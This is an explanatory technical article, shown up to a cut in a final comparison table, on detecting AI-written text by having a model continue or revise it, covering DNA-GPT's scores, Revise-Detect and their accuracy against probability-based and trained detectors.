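# Black-box detection of AI-written text by continuing or rewriting it: DNA-GPT, revision-based detectors and their accuracy gap

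## What can a detector learn from a model that returns only text?

Detectors of AI-written text score how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. One family of detectors asks a language model to continue, revise or regenerate the passage, then measures how similar the new text is to the original. A close match counts as evidence that a model wrote the passage. These detectors need only black-box access, which means they send text to a model and read the text it returns. Other detectors read a model's token probabilities or learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing, and the best of them usually score higher in benchmarks.

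The source model is the one suspected of having written the passage. The detector queries a rewriter, which may be the same model or a different one.

Readers are poor at spotting AI-written text without help. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) showed 35 students a mix of real and generated texts, and the students judged 54% of them correctly, barely better than chance. Their accuracy rose to 72% when a tool coloured each word by how high it ranked among a model's predictions, so the predictability of the words was a useful signal.

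### From probabilities to words

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, write this as yₜ ~ P(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, X), where X is the prompt and Yₜ₋₁ is the output so far. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detecting text from closed models, the token after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11, and the remaining probability is spread across the rest of the vocabulary.

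Two settings, temperature and top-p, change how the next token is drawn. Temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the distribution. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, "Joe" becomes 11 times as likely as "Donald" instead of 3.4 times, and near zero the most likely token is drawn almost every time. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines it. With p at 0.6, that set contains only "Joe" and "Biden", whose probabilities add up to 0.61, so "Donald" cannot be drawn.

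These settings matter for detection because they determine how predictable the text is. According to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, text generated by always maximising probability, or by sampling from a fixed number of top tokens, is more probable than human writing, while text from unrestricted sampling is less probable. Most systems favour the most probable tokens, since fluent output seems to require it, and the resulting shortage of unlikely words can be detected. Gehrmann and colleagues found that human texts used words outside the top 100 predictions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 2.41 times as often as generated texts did. With predictions from BERT, a model of a different design, the ratio was still 1.67.

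### What the user of a closed model can see

The most direct test would be to give the passage to the source model and read the probability it assigns to each token. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that most public programming interfaces (APIs) allowed this in early 2023, including GPT-3's but not ChatGPT's. The chat API that OpenAI now documents can return log probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, so it cannot score an essay written elsewhere. Even for generated tokens, it gives a real value only if the token is among the 20 most likely at its position, and returns −9999 otherwise. *Glimpse* estimates the part of the probability distribution that a proprietary model does not disclose, so that detectors built for full probabilities can still run.

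Newer models often disclose less. Google added log probabilities to its Gemini models on the Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer has since reported on Google's forum that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Newer models can also restrict sampling settings. Requests that set temperature or top-p can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A detection method from 2023 that prescribes a temperature may therefore not run as written.

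Each text the model returns is one sample from its hidden probability distribution. If the model gives "Joe" a probability of about 37% after "President", "Joe" should appear about 370 times in a thousand samples, so a detector can estimate the probability from the text alone by counting. Counting doesn't work for whole passages, because exact matches are too rare. If every token in a 100-token passage had a probability of one half, the model would reproduce the passage exactly about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A text-only detector therefore has to measure how closely the model's outputs resemble the passage, and its results depend heavily on what it prompts the model to write and how it measures resemblance.

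A detector can query a model in three ways. A continuation-based detector such as DNA-GPT cuts the passage short, has a model write the rest again and compares the new ending with the original. A revision-based detector has a model revise the whole passage and measures how much changed. A regeneration-based detector has a model write a new version, for instance by answering a guess at the original prompt, and compares it with the passage.

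### The competition

The oldest alternative, log-likelihood, averages the log probability of the passage's tokens under some model. A higher average suggests that a machine wrote the passage. Log-rank instead averages the logarithm of each token's rank in the model's predictions. A passage made entirely of the model's top-ranked tokens would score zero, and human writing tends to score higher.

DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Each copy is made by masking random two-word spans until 15% of the words are covered, then having a second model, T5, fill the gaps. Mitchell and colleagues made about 100 copies per passage. The score is d(x) = log p(x) − mean log p(x̃), where x is the passage and x̃ is an altered copy. In practice, this difference is divided by the spread of the copies' log p values. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak of the model's probability,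 so almost any change lowers that probability, whereas changes to human text may raise or lower it.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does not need the altered copies of the passage that DetectGPT uses. It keeps the passage fixed and compares the actual token at each position with others the model might have produced there. The score is (log p(x) − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over such alternatives. Machine passages scored around 3 and human ones near 0. The method needs only one pass through the model, and it finished in four minutes a job that took DetectGPT about 22 hours.

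Likelihood alone can make machine text look human when the prompt is unknown. Asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph that looks highly improbable without the prompt, and therefore human. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by dividing the passage's log perplexity (its average surprise per token under one model) by a cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a closely related second model. Binoculars used two versions of Falcon-7B, an open model. A low ratio suggests machine text. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

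The last comparator is RoBERTa, a fairly small language model for analysing text, which computes no such statistic. Researchers fine-tune it on passages labelled "human" or "machine" to predict the label. Such classifiers do very well on text that resembles their training set, but Bao and colleagues cite earlier work in which they do worse on unfamiliar subjects and source models.

### Three different things people mean by access

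The terms "black-box" and "white-box" conflate three independent questions: whether the detector can use the source model, whether it can read the token probabilities of any model at all, and whether it needs labelled texts for training.

| Detector | Needs the source model? | Reads token probabilities? | Trains on labelled texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, log-rank | No, though it can help | Yes | No |
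| DetectGPT | No, but loses accuracy without it | Yes | No |
| Fast-DetectGPT | No, though it can help | Yes | No |
| Binoculars | No | Yes, from two open models | No |
| RoBERTa classifier | No, only samples of machine text | No | Yes |
| DNA-GPT, text-only form | Yes by design, but only its text output | No | No |
| Revise-Detect (a 2023 revision method) | No | No | No |

The literature uses "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) defines white-box detection by access to the source model's output scores or weights. Bao and colleagues follow the same definition, so they call the setting "black-box" when Fast-DetectGPT scores ChatGPT's writing with a small open model. The benchmark *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) instead applies "white-box" to detectors that score text with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open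 model, and reserves "black-box" for methods like DNA-GPT and Revise-Detect that only exchange text with a model. Yet none of the detectors in that benchmark had access to the source models, according to its appendix. Binoculars, which uses Falcon's probabilities, also counts as "white-box" under this division.

The benchmark's usage is handier for comparing methods. It calls a detector white-box if it reads token probabilities from any model. When the model that wrote the text is closed, a detector can use an open model in its place, called a surrogate. Bao and colleagues assume that surrogates work because language models learn from overlapping human text and end up with similar word preferences. Their results support this for their own method, Fast-DetectGPT. On passages from five open models, it averaged 0.989 when the source model did the scoring and 0.968 with a surrogate, on a scale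 where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The surrogate was itself one of the five, which slightly inflates the second figure. DetectGPT fell further, from 0.955 to 0.874.

When a company hides its model's probabilities, a detector can still use those of another model. Someone who cannot see inside ChatGPT can download GPT-Neo or Falcon for free and run it on their own hardware, without sending the passage to anybody. Text-only methods therefore very often have to beat a detector that uses a free local model.

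A "zero-shot" detector does not train on labelled human and machine texts, but it still needs a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. People usually choose that threshold by looking at labelled texts, as Wu and colleagues did for the zero-shot detectors in *DetectRL*.

### How to read the scores

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. It depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so it needs no threshold. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give human texts more machine-like scores than machine texts.

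Suppose two detectors each rank 100 human and 100 machine texts from most to least likely to be machine-written. Detector A puts 10 machine texts at the top, then 5 human texts, then the other 90 machine texts, then the other 95 human texts. It ranks the machine text higher in 9,550 of the 10,000 human–machine pairs, so its AUROC is 0.955. Detector B puts 95 machine texts at the top, then 90 human texts, then the other 5 machine texts, then the other 10 human texts. It also orders 9,550 pairs correctly, giving it the same AUROC.

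A teacher might accept a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts. The share of machine texts it catches at that threshold is its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR). Detector B catches 95 of the 100 machine texts. Detector A catches 10, because lowering its threshold any further would also flag the other human texts it ranks highly.

The problem also affects real detectors, though less neatly. Yang and colleagues warn that two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can differ substantially for users. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC is often uncorrelated with the detection rate when the permitted false positive rate is below 1%, and they set their own limit at 0.01%.

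F1, the other common figure, does depend on a threshold. It combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are machine-written) with recall (the share of machine-written texts that are flagged): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), often multiplied by 100. At its best threshold, detector A flags all 100 machine texts and 5 human ones, for an F1 of 97.6. Detector B's best F1 is 97.4. F1 at the best threshold therefore shows the difference between them no better than AUROC does.

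F1 can also make a weak detector look better than it is. On a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that labels everything machine-written has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. A reported F1 of 70 on such a test set is therefore hardly better than having no detector at all.

*DetectRL* reports results that show this effect. One of its baselines measures entropy, the uncertainty of a model's predictions. On texts from prompts that paired human and machine examples, entropy had a precision of 50.02, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 66.68, but its AUROC was 0.289, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On another set, where human sentences replaced a quarter of each machine text, entropy again had an F1 of 66.68, higher than log-likelihood's 64.48, although its AUROC was 0.374 and log-likelihood's was 0.749.

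The threshold rule probably explains this. Wu and colleagues chose the threshold where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. If a detector ranks texts backwards, there may be no threshold where the true positive rate is higher, and then flagging everything ties with flagging nothing because the two rates are equal in both cases. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7, while flagging nothing gives an F1 of zero, which is what entropy scored on a third set of texts in the same benchmark.

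## How does DNA-GPT judge a passage by continuing it?

DNA-GPT tests whether a particular language model wrote a passage by having that model continue the passage's opening several times and measuring how much of the original ending's wording reappears. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) based DNA-GPT on the observation that, given the same opening, models of the time tended to produce very similar text on every run, while human endings were more diverse. They attribute this to a "likelihood gap", meaning that models write more probable continuations than people do. The "DNA" in the name stands for "divergent n-gram analysis", where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens.

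### Cutting the passage and continuing it

DNA-GPT cuts a passage S of L tokens in two at a truncation ratio γ. The first γL tokens, rounded up to a whole number, form the opening X, and the rest form the true ending Y₀. With γ at 0.5, a 300-token passage splits into an opening and an ending of 150 tokens each. The detector then prompts the source model K times to continue X, which gives the continuations Y₁ to Yₖ.

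Sometimes the prompt for the passage is available, as when a Reddit answer appears below its question. The detector then sends the question to the model along with X. Fake news usually comes without its prompt, so the detector sends only X.

Yang and colleagues tried seven truncation ratios between 0.02 and 0.98 and got the best results in the middle of the range. A very short opening allows so many continuations that the model rarely reproduces even its own earlier ending, while a very long one leaves little text to generate. A ratio of 0.5 worked well for every model and dataset in this test.

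The sampling temperature matters for the same reason. Yang and colleagues used 0.7 in most experiments. When they raised it to 1.0 and 1.4, AUROC fell, and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell further. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that DNA-GPT performs poorly except at low temperature or top-p values.

### Scoring the shared phrases

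If the source model returns only text, the detector compares the endings with a black-box score, the BScore:

BScore = (1/K) Σₖ Σₙ f(n) × |grams(Yₖ, n) ∩ grams(Y₀, n)| / ( |Yₖ| × |grams(Y₀, n)| )

The first sum runs over the K continuations and the second over n-gram lengths from 4 to 25. Here grams(Y, n) is the set of n-grams in the text Y, so the numerator counts the n-grams that a continuation shares with the true ending. Dividing by |grams(Y₀, n)| turns that count into a share of the true ending's n-grams. Dividing by |Yₖ|, the length of the continuation, stops long continuations from scoring higher just because they contain more text. The weight f(n) = n log n makes long matches count more than short ones.

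Suppose the true ending is "regular exercise lowers the risk of heart disease", which has eight words. The model writes two continuations:

- Y₁: "daily exercise lowers the risk of heart attacks"
- Y₂: "regular exercise improves sleep and reduces daily stress"

Y₁ shares a run of six words with the true ending, from "exercise" to "heart". That run contains three 4-grams, two 5-grams and one 6-gram. With natural logarithms, the sum for Y₁ is:

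| n | n-grams in the true ending | Shared with Y₁ | f(n) | f(n) × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 5.55 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 8.05 | 4.02 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 10.75 | 3.58 |

The last column adds up to 10.93. Dividing by the eight words of Y₁ gives 1.37. Y₂ shares only "regular exercise", which is shorter than four words, so its score is 0. The BScore is the average of 1.37 and 0, or 0.68.

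Changing a single word can remove most of the score. If Y₁ had been "regular exercise lowers your risk of heart disease", it would match the true ending in seven of eight positions instead of six. But "your" breaks the match into runs of three and four words, which leaves one shared 4-gram and a contribution of only 0.14. A paraphrase with the same meaning but no run of four words in common would get zero. The software matches words slightly more loosely than the formula does. Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) note in *ExaGPT*, a paper on a rival detector, that the original code ignores capitals and reduces words to their stems before matching, so "lowers" and "lowered" count as the same word.

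Yang and colleagues chose the weights and the n-gram range by trial. They set the upper limit at 25 because longer matches were rare. For the lower limit, they compared values from 1 to 6 on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003, and settled on 4. For the weight, they compared six functions and chose n log n, although the steeper eⁿ did better on one of the models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, eⁿ caught an average of 72.6% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, against 48.1% for n log n. On text-davinci-003, it caught 35.4%, against 44.8%. They acknowledge that their choice may not be optimal. They also based it on texts from Reddit, PubMedQA and XSum, three of the four datasets in their main results, so those results may somewhat overstate the accuracy of a method presented as needing no training.

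### Scoring with probabilities

The second score, the WScore, is for models that disclose token probabilities:

WScore = (1/K) Σₖ log [ p(Y₀ | X) / p(Yₖ | X) ]

Here p(Y | X) is the probability the model assigns to the ending Y after the opening X. The WScore is the log probability of the true ending minus the average log probability of the model's own continuations. If the true ending has a log probability of −20 and two continuations have −18 and −21, the WScore is −20 − (−19.5) = −0.5, so the model assigns the true ending about the same probability as its own continuations. With the same continuations, a human ending with a log probability of −45 would score −25.5.

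Unlike the BScore, the WScore does not require shared wording, so it can detect an ending that the model could well have written even if none of the K continuations reproduces it.

To compute it, the detector needs the model's probabilities for a supplied text as well as for the tokens the model generates. Of the OpenAI models in the study, only text-davinci-003 provided token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, that model became unavailable on 4 January 2024.

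### Results on the models of 2023

Yang and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two open models, LLaMa-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Their main datasets were 200 Reddit answers on physics and biology, 200 scientific abstracts, 150 answers to biomedical questions from PubMedQA and 200 news articles from XSum. The abstracts appeared on *Nature*'s website on 23 April 2023, the day of the experiments on them, so the models had probably not seen them. Most passages were between 1,000 and 2,000 characters long, and Yang and colleagues warn that the method may fail on much shorter or longer ones.

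The table shows the results for GPT-4, whose API gave no probabilities. Each cell gives AUROC, then TPR at 1% FPR. DNA-GPT ran in three settings: γ = 0.7 and K = 20 with the prompt, and γ = 0.5 and K = 10 both with and without it. GPTZero is a commercial detector, and OpenAI's classifier is a supervised detector fine-tuned on text from 34 models.

| Dataset | DNA-GPT, range over three settings | GPTZero | OpenAI classifier |
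|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.988–0.996; 85–91% | 0.945; 36% | 0.716; 5% |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.952–0.968; 55–75% | 0.761; 11% | 0.961; 73% |
| PubMedQA | 0.911–0.961; 15–50% | 0.877; 44% | 0.949; 52% |
| XSum | 0.877–0.941; 12–33% | 0.796; 36% | 0.778; 31% |

In its best setting, DNA-GPT has the highest AUROC in every row, but it doesn't always have the highest detection rate. On XSum, GPTZero caught 36% of GPT-4's texts at a 1% false positive rate, more than DNA-GPT did in any setting. On PubMedQA, the OpenAI classifier had the highest rate by a small margin. The paper's claim that DNA-GPT consistently beats the supervised detectors on both measures does not hold for these two datasets.

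The XSum row also shows that a higher AUROC can come with a lower detection rate. DNA-GPT's best AUROC there was 0.941, without the prompt, but that setting caught only 12% of the machine-written texts. With the prompt and γ at 0.7, AUROC was 0.917 and the detection rate was 33%.

The detection rates depend on a threshold set by the two or three highest-scoring human texts, since one per cent of 200 texts is two. One unusually formulaic news article could raise that threshold and sharply reduce the share of machine texts caught. Differences of a few points between detectors in this table may well be due to chance.

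On German text, DNA-GPT's AUROC was 0.93 for text-davinci-003 using the model's probabilities, and 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo without them. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.90 and 0.94 on the same two models. GPTZero scored about 0.12 on both, which means it mostly ranked human text as more likely to be AI-written than the AI text, though Yang and colleagues describe its performance as no better than guessing.

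### What the probabilities were worth

Yang and colleagues could run both scores on the same passages because text-davinci-003's probabilities were available. They could make the same comparison with the open models. The figures below are for known prompts, and the text-davinci-003 rows use γ = 0.7 and K = 20.

| Source model | Dataset | BScore: AUROC; TPR at 1% FPR | WScore: AUROC; TPR at 1% FPR |
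|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Reddit | 0.980; 62.5% | 1.000; 100% |
| text-davinci-003 | Scientific abstracts | 0.972; 83.0% | 0.997; 92.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | PubMedQA | 0.869; 21.3% | 0.994; 81.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | XSum | 0.866; 26.0% | 0.986; 90.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Reddit | 0.905; 54.6% | 0.983; 91.5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | XSum | 0.902; 52.7% | 0.956; 66.2% |
| LLaMa-13B | Reddit | 0.912; 54.5% | 0.904; 40.0% |
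| LLaMa-13B | XSum | 0.889; 46.7% | 0.846; 20.0% |

For text-davinci-003, using the probabilities raised the detection rate on XSum from 26% to 90%. Some of the gap in AUROC came from the settings. With γ at 0.5 and K at 10, the BScore's AUROC on XSum rose from 0.866 to 0.980, close to the WScore's 1.000, but its detection rate was still only 51%, compared with 100% for the WScore.

With LLaMa-13B, the text-only score instead does better on both datasets. The paper does not explain why. This reversal is not a general feature of open models, since the WScore did better on GPT-NeoX-20B, also an open model, when the detector knew the prompt. But because of the reversal, the text-davinci-003 result can't be used as a general estimate of how much detection worsens without access to probabilities.

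Using probabilities did not guarantee success either. DetectGPT, which also uses them, had an AUROC of only 0.58 on the Reddit answers from text-davinci-003 and 0.82 on XSum, even with 100 altered copies per passage. It never detected more than 2.4% of the machine texts. These results are far below those it had in the tests by Bao and colleagues, which makes DetectGPT a weak baseline here.

### How many continuations it takes

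A single continuation may differ from the original ending by chance, even if the model wrote the passage. Yang and colleagues therefore give a mathematical argument for how many continuations, K, are needed. The argument applies to any measure of distance between two endings.

An opening can have two endings, one by a person and one by the model. One assumption is that the human ending is farther from the model's continuations on average, by more than some amount Δ. Another is that the individual distances are "sub-Gaussian", which roughly means that extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve, with σ measuring their spread. The detector can only estimate the true average distance for each ending, using the mean of K samples.

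Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits how far off that mean can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most about √(σ log(2/δ) / K). In the worst case the human ending's distance comes out too low by that amount and the machine ending's too high. The gap that the detector observes is then still at least

Δ − 2√(σ log(2/δ) / K)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This is positive if K is greater than 4σ log(2/δ) / Δ². The paper writes the result as K = Ω(σ log(1/δ) / Δ²), where Ω means "at least of the order of".

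The number of continuations the detector needs, K, depends most on the size of the gap, Δ. Halving Δ quadruples K, while reducing the allowed chance of error, δ, from 1% to 0.01% only about doubles it.

The argument doesn't give a value for K, because nobody knows σ and Δ for a real passage. It also assumes a gap between human and machine endings without proving it. More continuations make each passage's score more precise, but some human passages are so conventional that the model would write something close to them, and no value of K will make those look human.

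In the experiments, AUROC levelled off at about 10 continuations for the BScore and 5 for the WScore, while the detection rate levelled off at around 5 for both. Yang and colleagues recommend using between 5 and 10 continuations.

### Matched phrases as evidence

Most detectors return only a number. DNA-GPT can also show which phrases the model wrote again. Yang and colleagues define the evidence Eₙ as every n-gram of the true ending that occurs in at least one continuation:

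Eₙ = ⋃ₖ ( grams(Yₖ, n) ∩ grams(Y₀, n) )

In one example from the DNA-GPT paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an abstract from the title of a paper on relocating wildlife. The second half of the abstract states that projects which took account of the people involved had a "1.5 times greater likelihood of success". When the model continued the same opening again, it gave a success rate "1.57 times higher" and ended with nearly the same sentence. The BScore was 0.396, compared with 0.004 for the human abstract with the same title.

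Other examples are less clear-cut. The model's answer on whether laypeople can operate a breathing device scored 0.026, about a fifteenth of the wildlife abstract's score, although the corresponding human text scored 0.000. In the paper's opening example, on breast cancer mortality, 3 of 20 continuations contained long identical stretches.

Koike and colleagues tested whether such evidence helps people decide when to trust the detector. Four people with a background in language technology saw 96 of DNA-GPT's verdicts with the matched 8-grams and judged whether each verdict was correct. Half of the verdicts were correct, so guessing would give about 48 correct judgements, and the participants made 51 (53.1%). The low score may be partly due to the display, which showed stemmed words such as "possibl" and "automot". When the participants saw evidence from Koike and colleagues' own detector,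 which shows similar phrases from a collection of human and machine texts, they judged 61.5% of verdicts correctly, or eight more than with DNA-GPT.

A long match is also weak evidence if the phrase is common. One of the paper's examples includes "On the other hand, in cases where", which many people write. Yang and colleagues warn that a passage can be misclassified despite substantial evidence, and advise particular care in cases of student plagiarism.

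### Texts the model has memorised

The method fails on human writing that the model has memorized. Given the opening of a famous passage, a model may reproduce the rest, and the match then looks like proof that the model wrote the passage.

Yang and colleagues examined this with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles widely used for training. They gave text-davinci-003 the first 30 words of each of 100 articles. In 13 cases, its output matched the original word for word for three consecutive sentences. When GPT-3.5 Turbo continued an article about the James Bond film *Die Another Day*, its output included 27 consecutive tokens identical to the human text.

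They then ran the detector on 300 items from the collection. For GPT-4, AUROC was 0.908, but the detector caught only 0.33% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. For text-davinci-003, it caught 7% with the BScore and 0.67% with the WScore, despite AUROCs of 0.944 and 0.967. A few recited articles are enough to cause this because they score higher than nearly all the machine texts, so a threshold that keeps false positives to 1% must also be higher than nearly all the machine scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception, with a detection rate of 93%, even though the paper's examples of copying come from that model.

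Yang and colleagues argue that asking who wrote a text makes little sense when the model is reproducing a human original, and they recommend testing detectors on recent texts. That is reasonable for an experiment, but someone checking a real document can't choose one the model has never seen, and may not know whether the model has seen it.

### Passages with two authors

DNA-GPT judges a passage by its ending, so it can work as usual when a person starts an essay and a model finishes it. But if the model writes the beginning and a person writes the end, the detector compares its own continuations with human writing and is likely to miss the part the model wrote.

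For such cases Yang and colleagues propose a sliding window: split the passage into parts, test each part separately, and flag the whole passage if any part looks machine-written. They tried it on Reddit and XSum texts by joining a half written by GPT-3.5 Turbo to a half written by a person, then splitting each text into two parts. The sliding window did better than GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier, which were run on the whole text because they did not accept passages as short as the parts.

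This was an easy version of the problem because the author changed only once, and splitting the text in half would put the break close to that change. In real drafts, authors may alternate from sentence to sentence. Testing several parts also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each part has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one part is wrongly flagged is about 2% with two parts and almost 10% with ten.

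### When the source model is unknown

All of these results assume that the detector knows which model to ask. If there are several suspects, it can continue the passage with each of them and rank the scores. Yang and colleagues call this model sourcing. They tested it on pairs of models, so the task was to tell one model's writing from another's:

| Pair | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 0.968 | 46.0% |
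| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.998 | 92.6% |
| LLaMa-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.999 | 99.0% |
| LLaMa-13B and GPT-4 | 0.998 | 94.0% |
| LLaMa-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.870 | 45.6% |

Each of the two hard pairs contains similar models. One pair is two OpenAI chat models, and the other is two open models without chat training. Choosing among dozens of current models would be harder than choosing between two, and each candidate requires its own set of K continuations. A ranking also puts some model first even if the real author is not on the list.

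If GPT-3.5 Turbo's continuations resemble its own texts much more than they resemble GPT-4's, a detector that queries GPT-3.5 Turbo will score GPT-4's writing as less machine-like. Small changes to the same model affected detection less. Yang and colleagues stored texts from early April 2023 and tested them again with updated versions of the models on 14 May. AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.987 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.993 to 0.990 for GPT-4, while the detection rates rose.

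When the source model is completely unknown, DNA-GPT uses a small surrogate model and computes the score from the surrogate's probabilities. This was less accurate than using the true source model. On Reddit answers from the five source models, OPT-125M, a surrogate with only 125 million parameters, gave AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.82, and a GPT-2 model of similar size gave 0.68 to 0.78. The true source model and its probabilities gave 0.90 to 1.00 on the same dataset. In earlier work described in the survey by Yang and colleagues, OPT-125M had detected text about as well as the source model itself.

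Larger surrogates do not seem to solve the problem. In *SPADE*, Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) ran DNA-GPT's probability score with three surrogates of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two newer benchmarks, and average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.80.

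## How do revision-based detectors turn edits into a verdict?

A revision-based detector sends a rewriter the whole passage to edit. If the passage comes back almost unaltered, the detector treats it as probably machine-written. DNA-GPT depends on the source model reproducing an ending it has not seen, whereas a rewriter starts from the full text. Most human writing therefore also comes back recognisable, so the detector has to measure how much has changed.

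Revise-Detect uses a general revision, Raidar combines several kinds of rewrite, and GECScore uses only grammar corrections. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) includes all three in a toolkit of 61 detectors for text, images and audio, and reports that its versions reproduce the published results.

### One revision and a similarity score

In *Beat LLMs at Their Own Game*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) put "Revise the following text:" in front of a passage and sent it to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). They expected ChatGPT to change machine-written text less than human-written text because machine-written text already fits the statistical patterns ChatGPT has learned.

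One example is a bill about cruise ships in Alaska. ChatGPT changed the opening of the human summary from "Authorizes passenger transportation in foreign-flag cruise vessels" to "This legislation permits travel for passengers on foreign-flag cruise vessels", and it restructured a long sentence. When it revised its own summary of the same bill, it mostly replaced single words, for instance changing "notification period" to "notice period".

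To measure the change, the detector uses BARTScore. BART is a language model that reads one text and writes another. Here it reads the revised text, and the detector records the probability it gives to each token of the original:

BARTScore = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, x̃, θ)

In this formula, xₜ is the t-th token of the original, x̃ is the revised text and θ is BART's parameters. A score closer to zero means the original is easier to reconstruct from the revision. The formula is a sum, but the values in the paper look like averages per token. For answers to financial questions, the mean score was −1.37 for ChatGPT and −2.50 for humans, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 25% and 8%. The two Alaska summaries scored −0.71 and −2.67.

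BARTScore compares two texts using token probabilities from BART, so ChatGPT needs to supply only text. BARTScore also penalizes small wording changes less than DNA-GPT's BScore does, because one synonym in the middle of a sentence makes one token less probable without breaking the match around it.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. Zhu and colleagues chose theirs by trying 10,000 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest scores in a labelled dataset and keeping the most accurate one.

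### Where the average of 0.90 comes from

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of answers to questions and three sets of summaries. ChatGPT generated all the machine texts. The other zero-shot detectors needed token probabilities, which came from GPT-2-medium, a small open model from 2019. Revise-Detect averaged an AUROC of 0.90, while the five probability methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.71. The table shows two of the five.

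| Dataset | Log-rank | DetectGPT | Revise-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance answers | 0.986 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
| Medical answers | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| Reddit answers | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.992 |
| News summaries | 0.561 | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Government report summaries | 0.369 | 0.436 | 0.756 |
| Bill summaries | 0.358 | 0.366 | 0.868 |
| Average | 0.709 | 0.649 | 0.901 |

Log-rank, one of the oldest methods, did better than Revise-Detect on finance and medicine, and very slightly better on Reddit. Revise-Detect's higher average therefore comes entirely from the summaries, where it averaged 0.83 and log-rank averaged 0.43.

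On bills and government reports, log-rank mostly scored human summaries as more machine-like than ChatGPT's. Zhu and colleagues suggest this happened because GPT-2-medium was unfamiliar with some of ChatGPT's writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same small model separated ChatGPT's answers from human ones almost perfectly. Official summaries also contain many stock phrases, which may have made the human versions unusually predictable.

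Differences in length may have helped Revise-Detect on these datasets. The human summaries of government reports averaged 303 words and ChatGPT's averaged 152. When ChatGPT revised them, it shortened the human ones by 26% and its own by 3%. A longer summary leaves more to cut, so some of the difference in edits may reflect length rather than authorship.

The baselines were also weak. Zhu and colleagues ran DetectGPT with 10 altered copies per passage instead of about 100, and their experiments, run before June 2023, predate Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. They report AUROC and accuracy but no detection rate at a low false positive rate, so their results don't show how many machine-written texts the method would catch if it were set to rarely flag human writing.

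The choice of similarity measure made a large difference. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, averaged 0.876, while BLEU and ROUGE-2, which count shared n-grams, averaged 0.773 and 0.762. BARTScore had the highest average, but Zhu and colleagues compared the measures on the same six datasets they used for their main results, so the figure of 0.90 may be slightly optimistic.

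Revise-Detect could also use ChatGPT to rewrite text from other models. It scored 0.954 on finance and 0.979 on medicine for text from Vicuna, an open chat model, and 0.834 and 0.914 for text from text-davinci-003.

### Comparison with a trained classifier

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on each dataset in turn and tested it on held-out texts from that dataset and on the other five datasets. For Revise-Detect, they chose the threshold on one dataset and tested it in the same way. These are the average accuracies over the six datasets:

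| Method | Same dataset | Other five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 99.3% | 66.9% |
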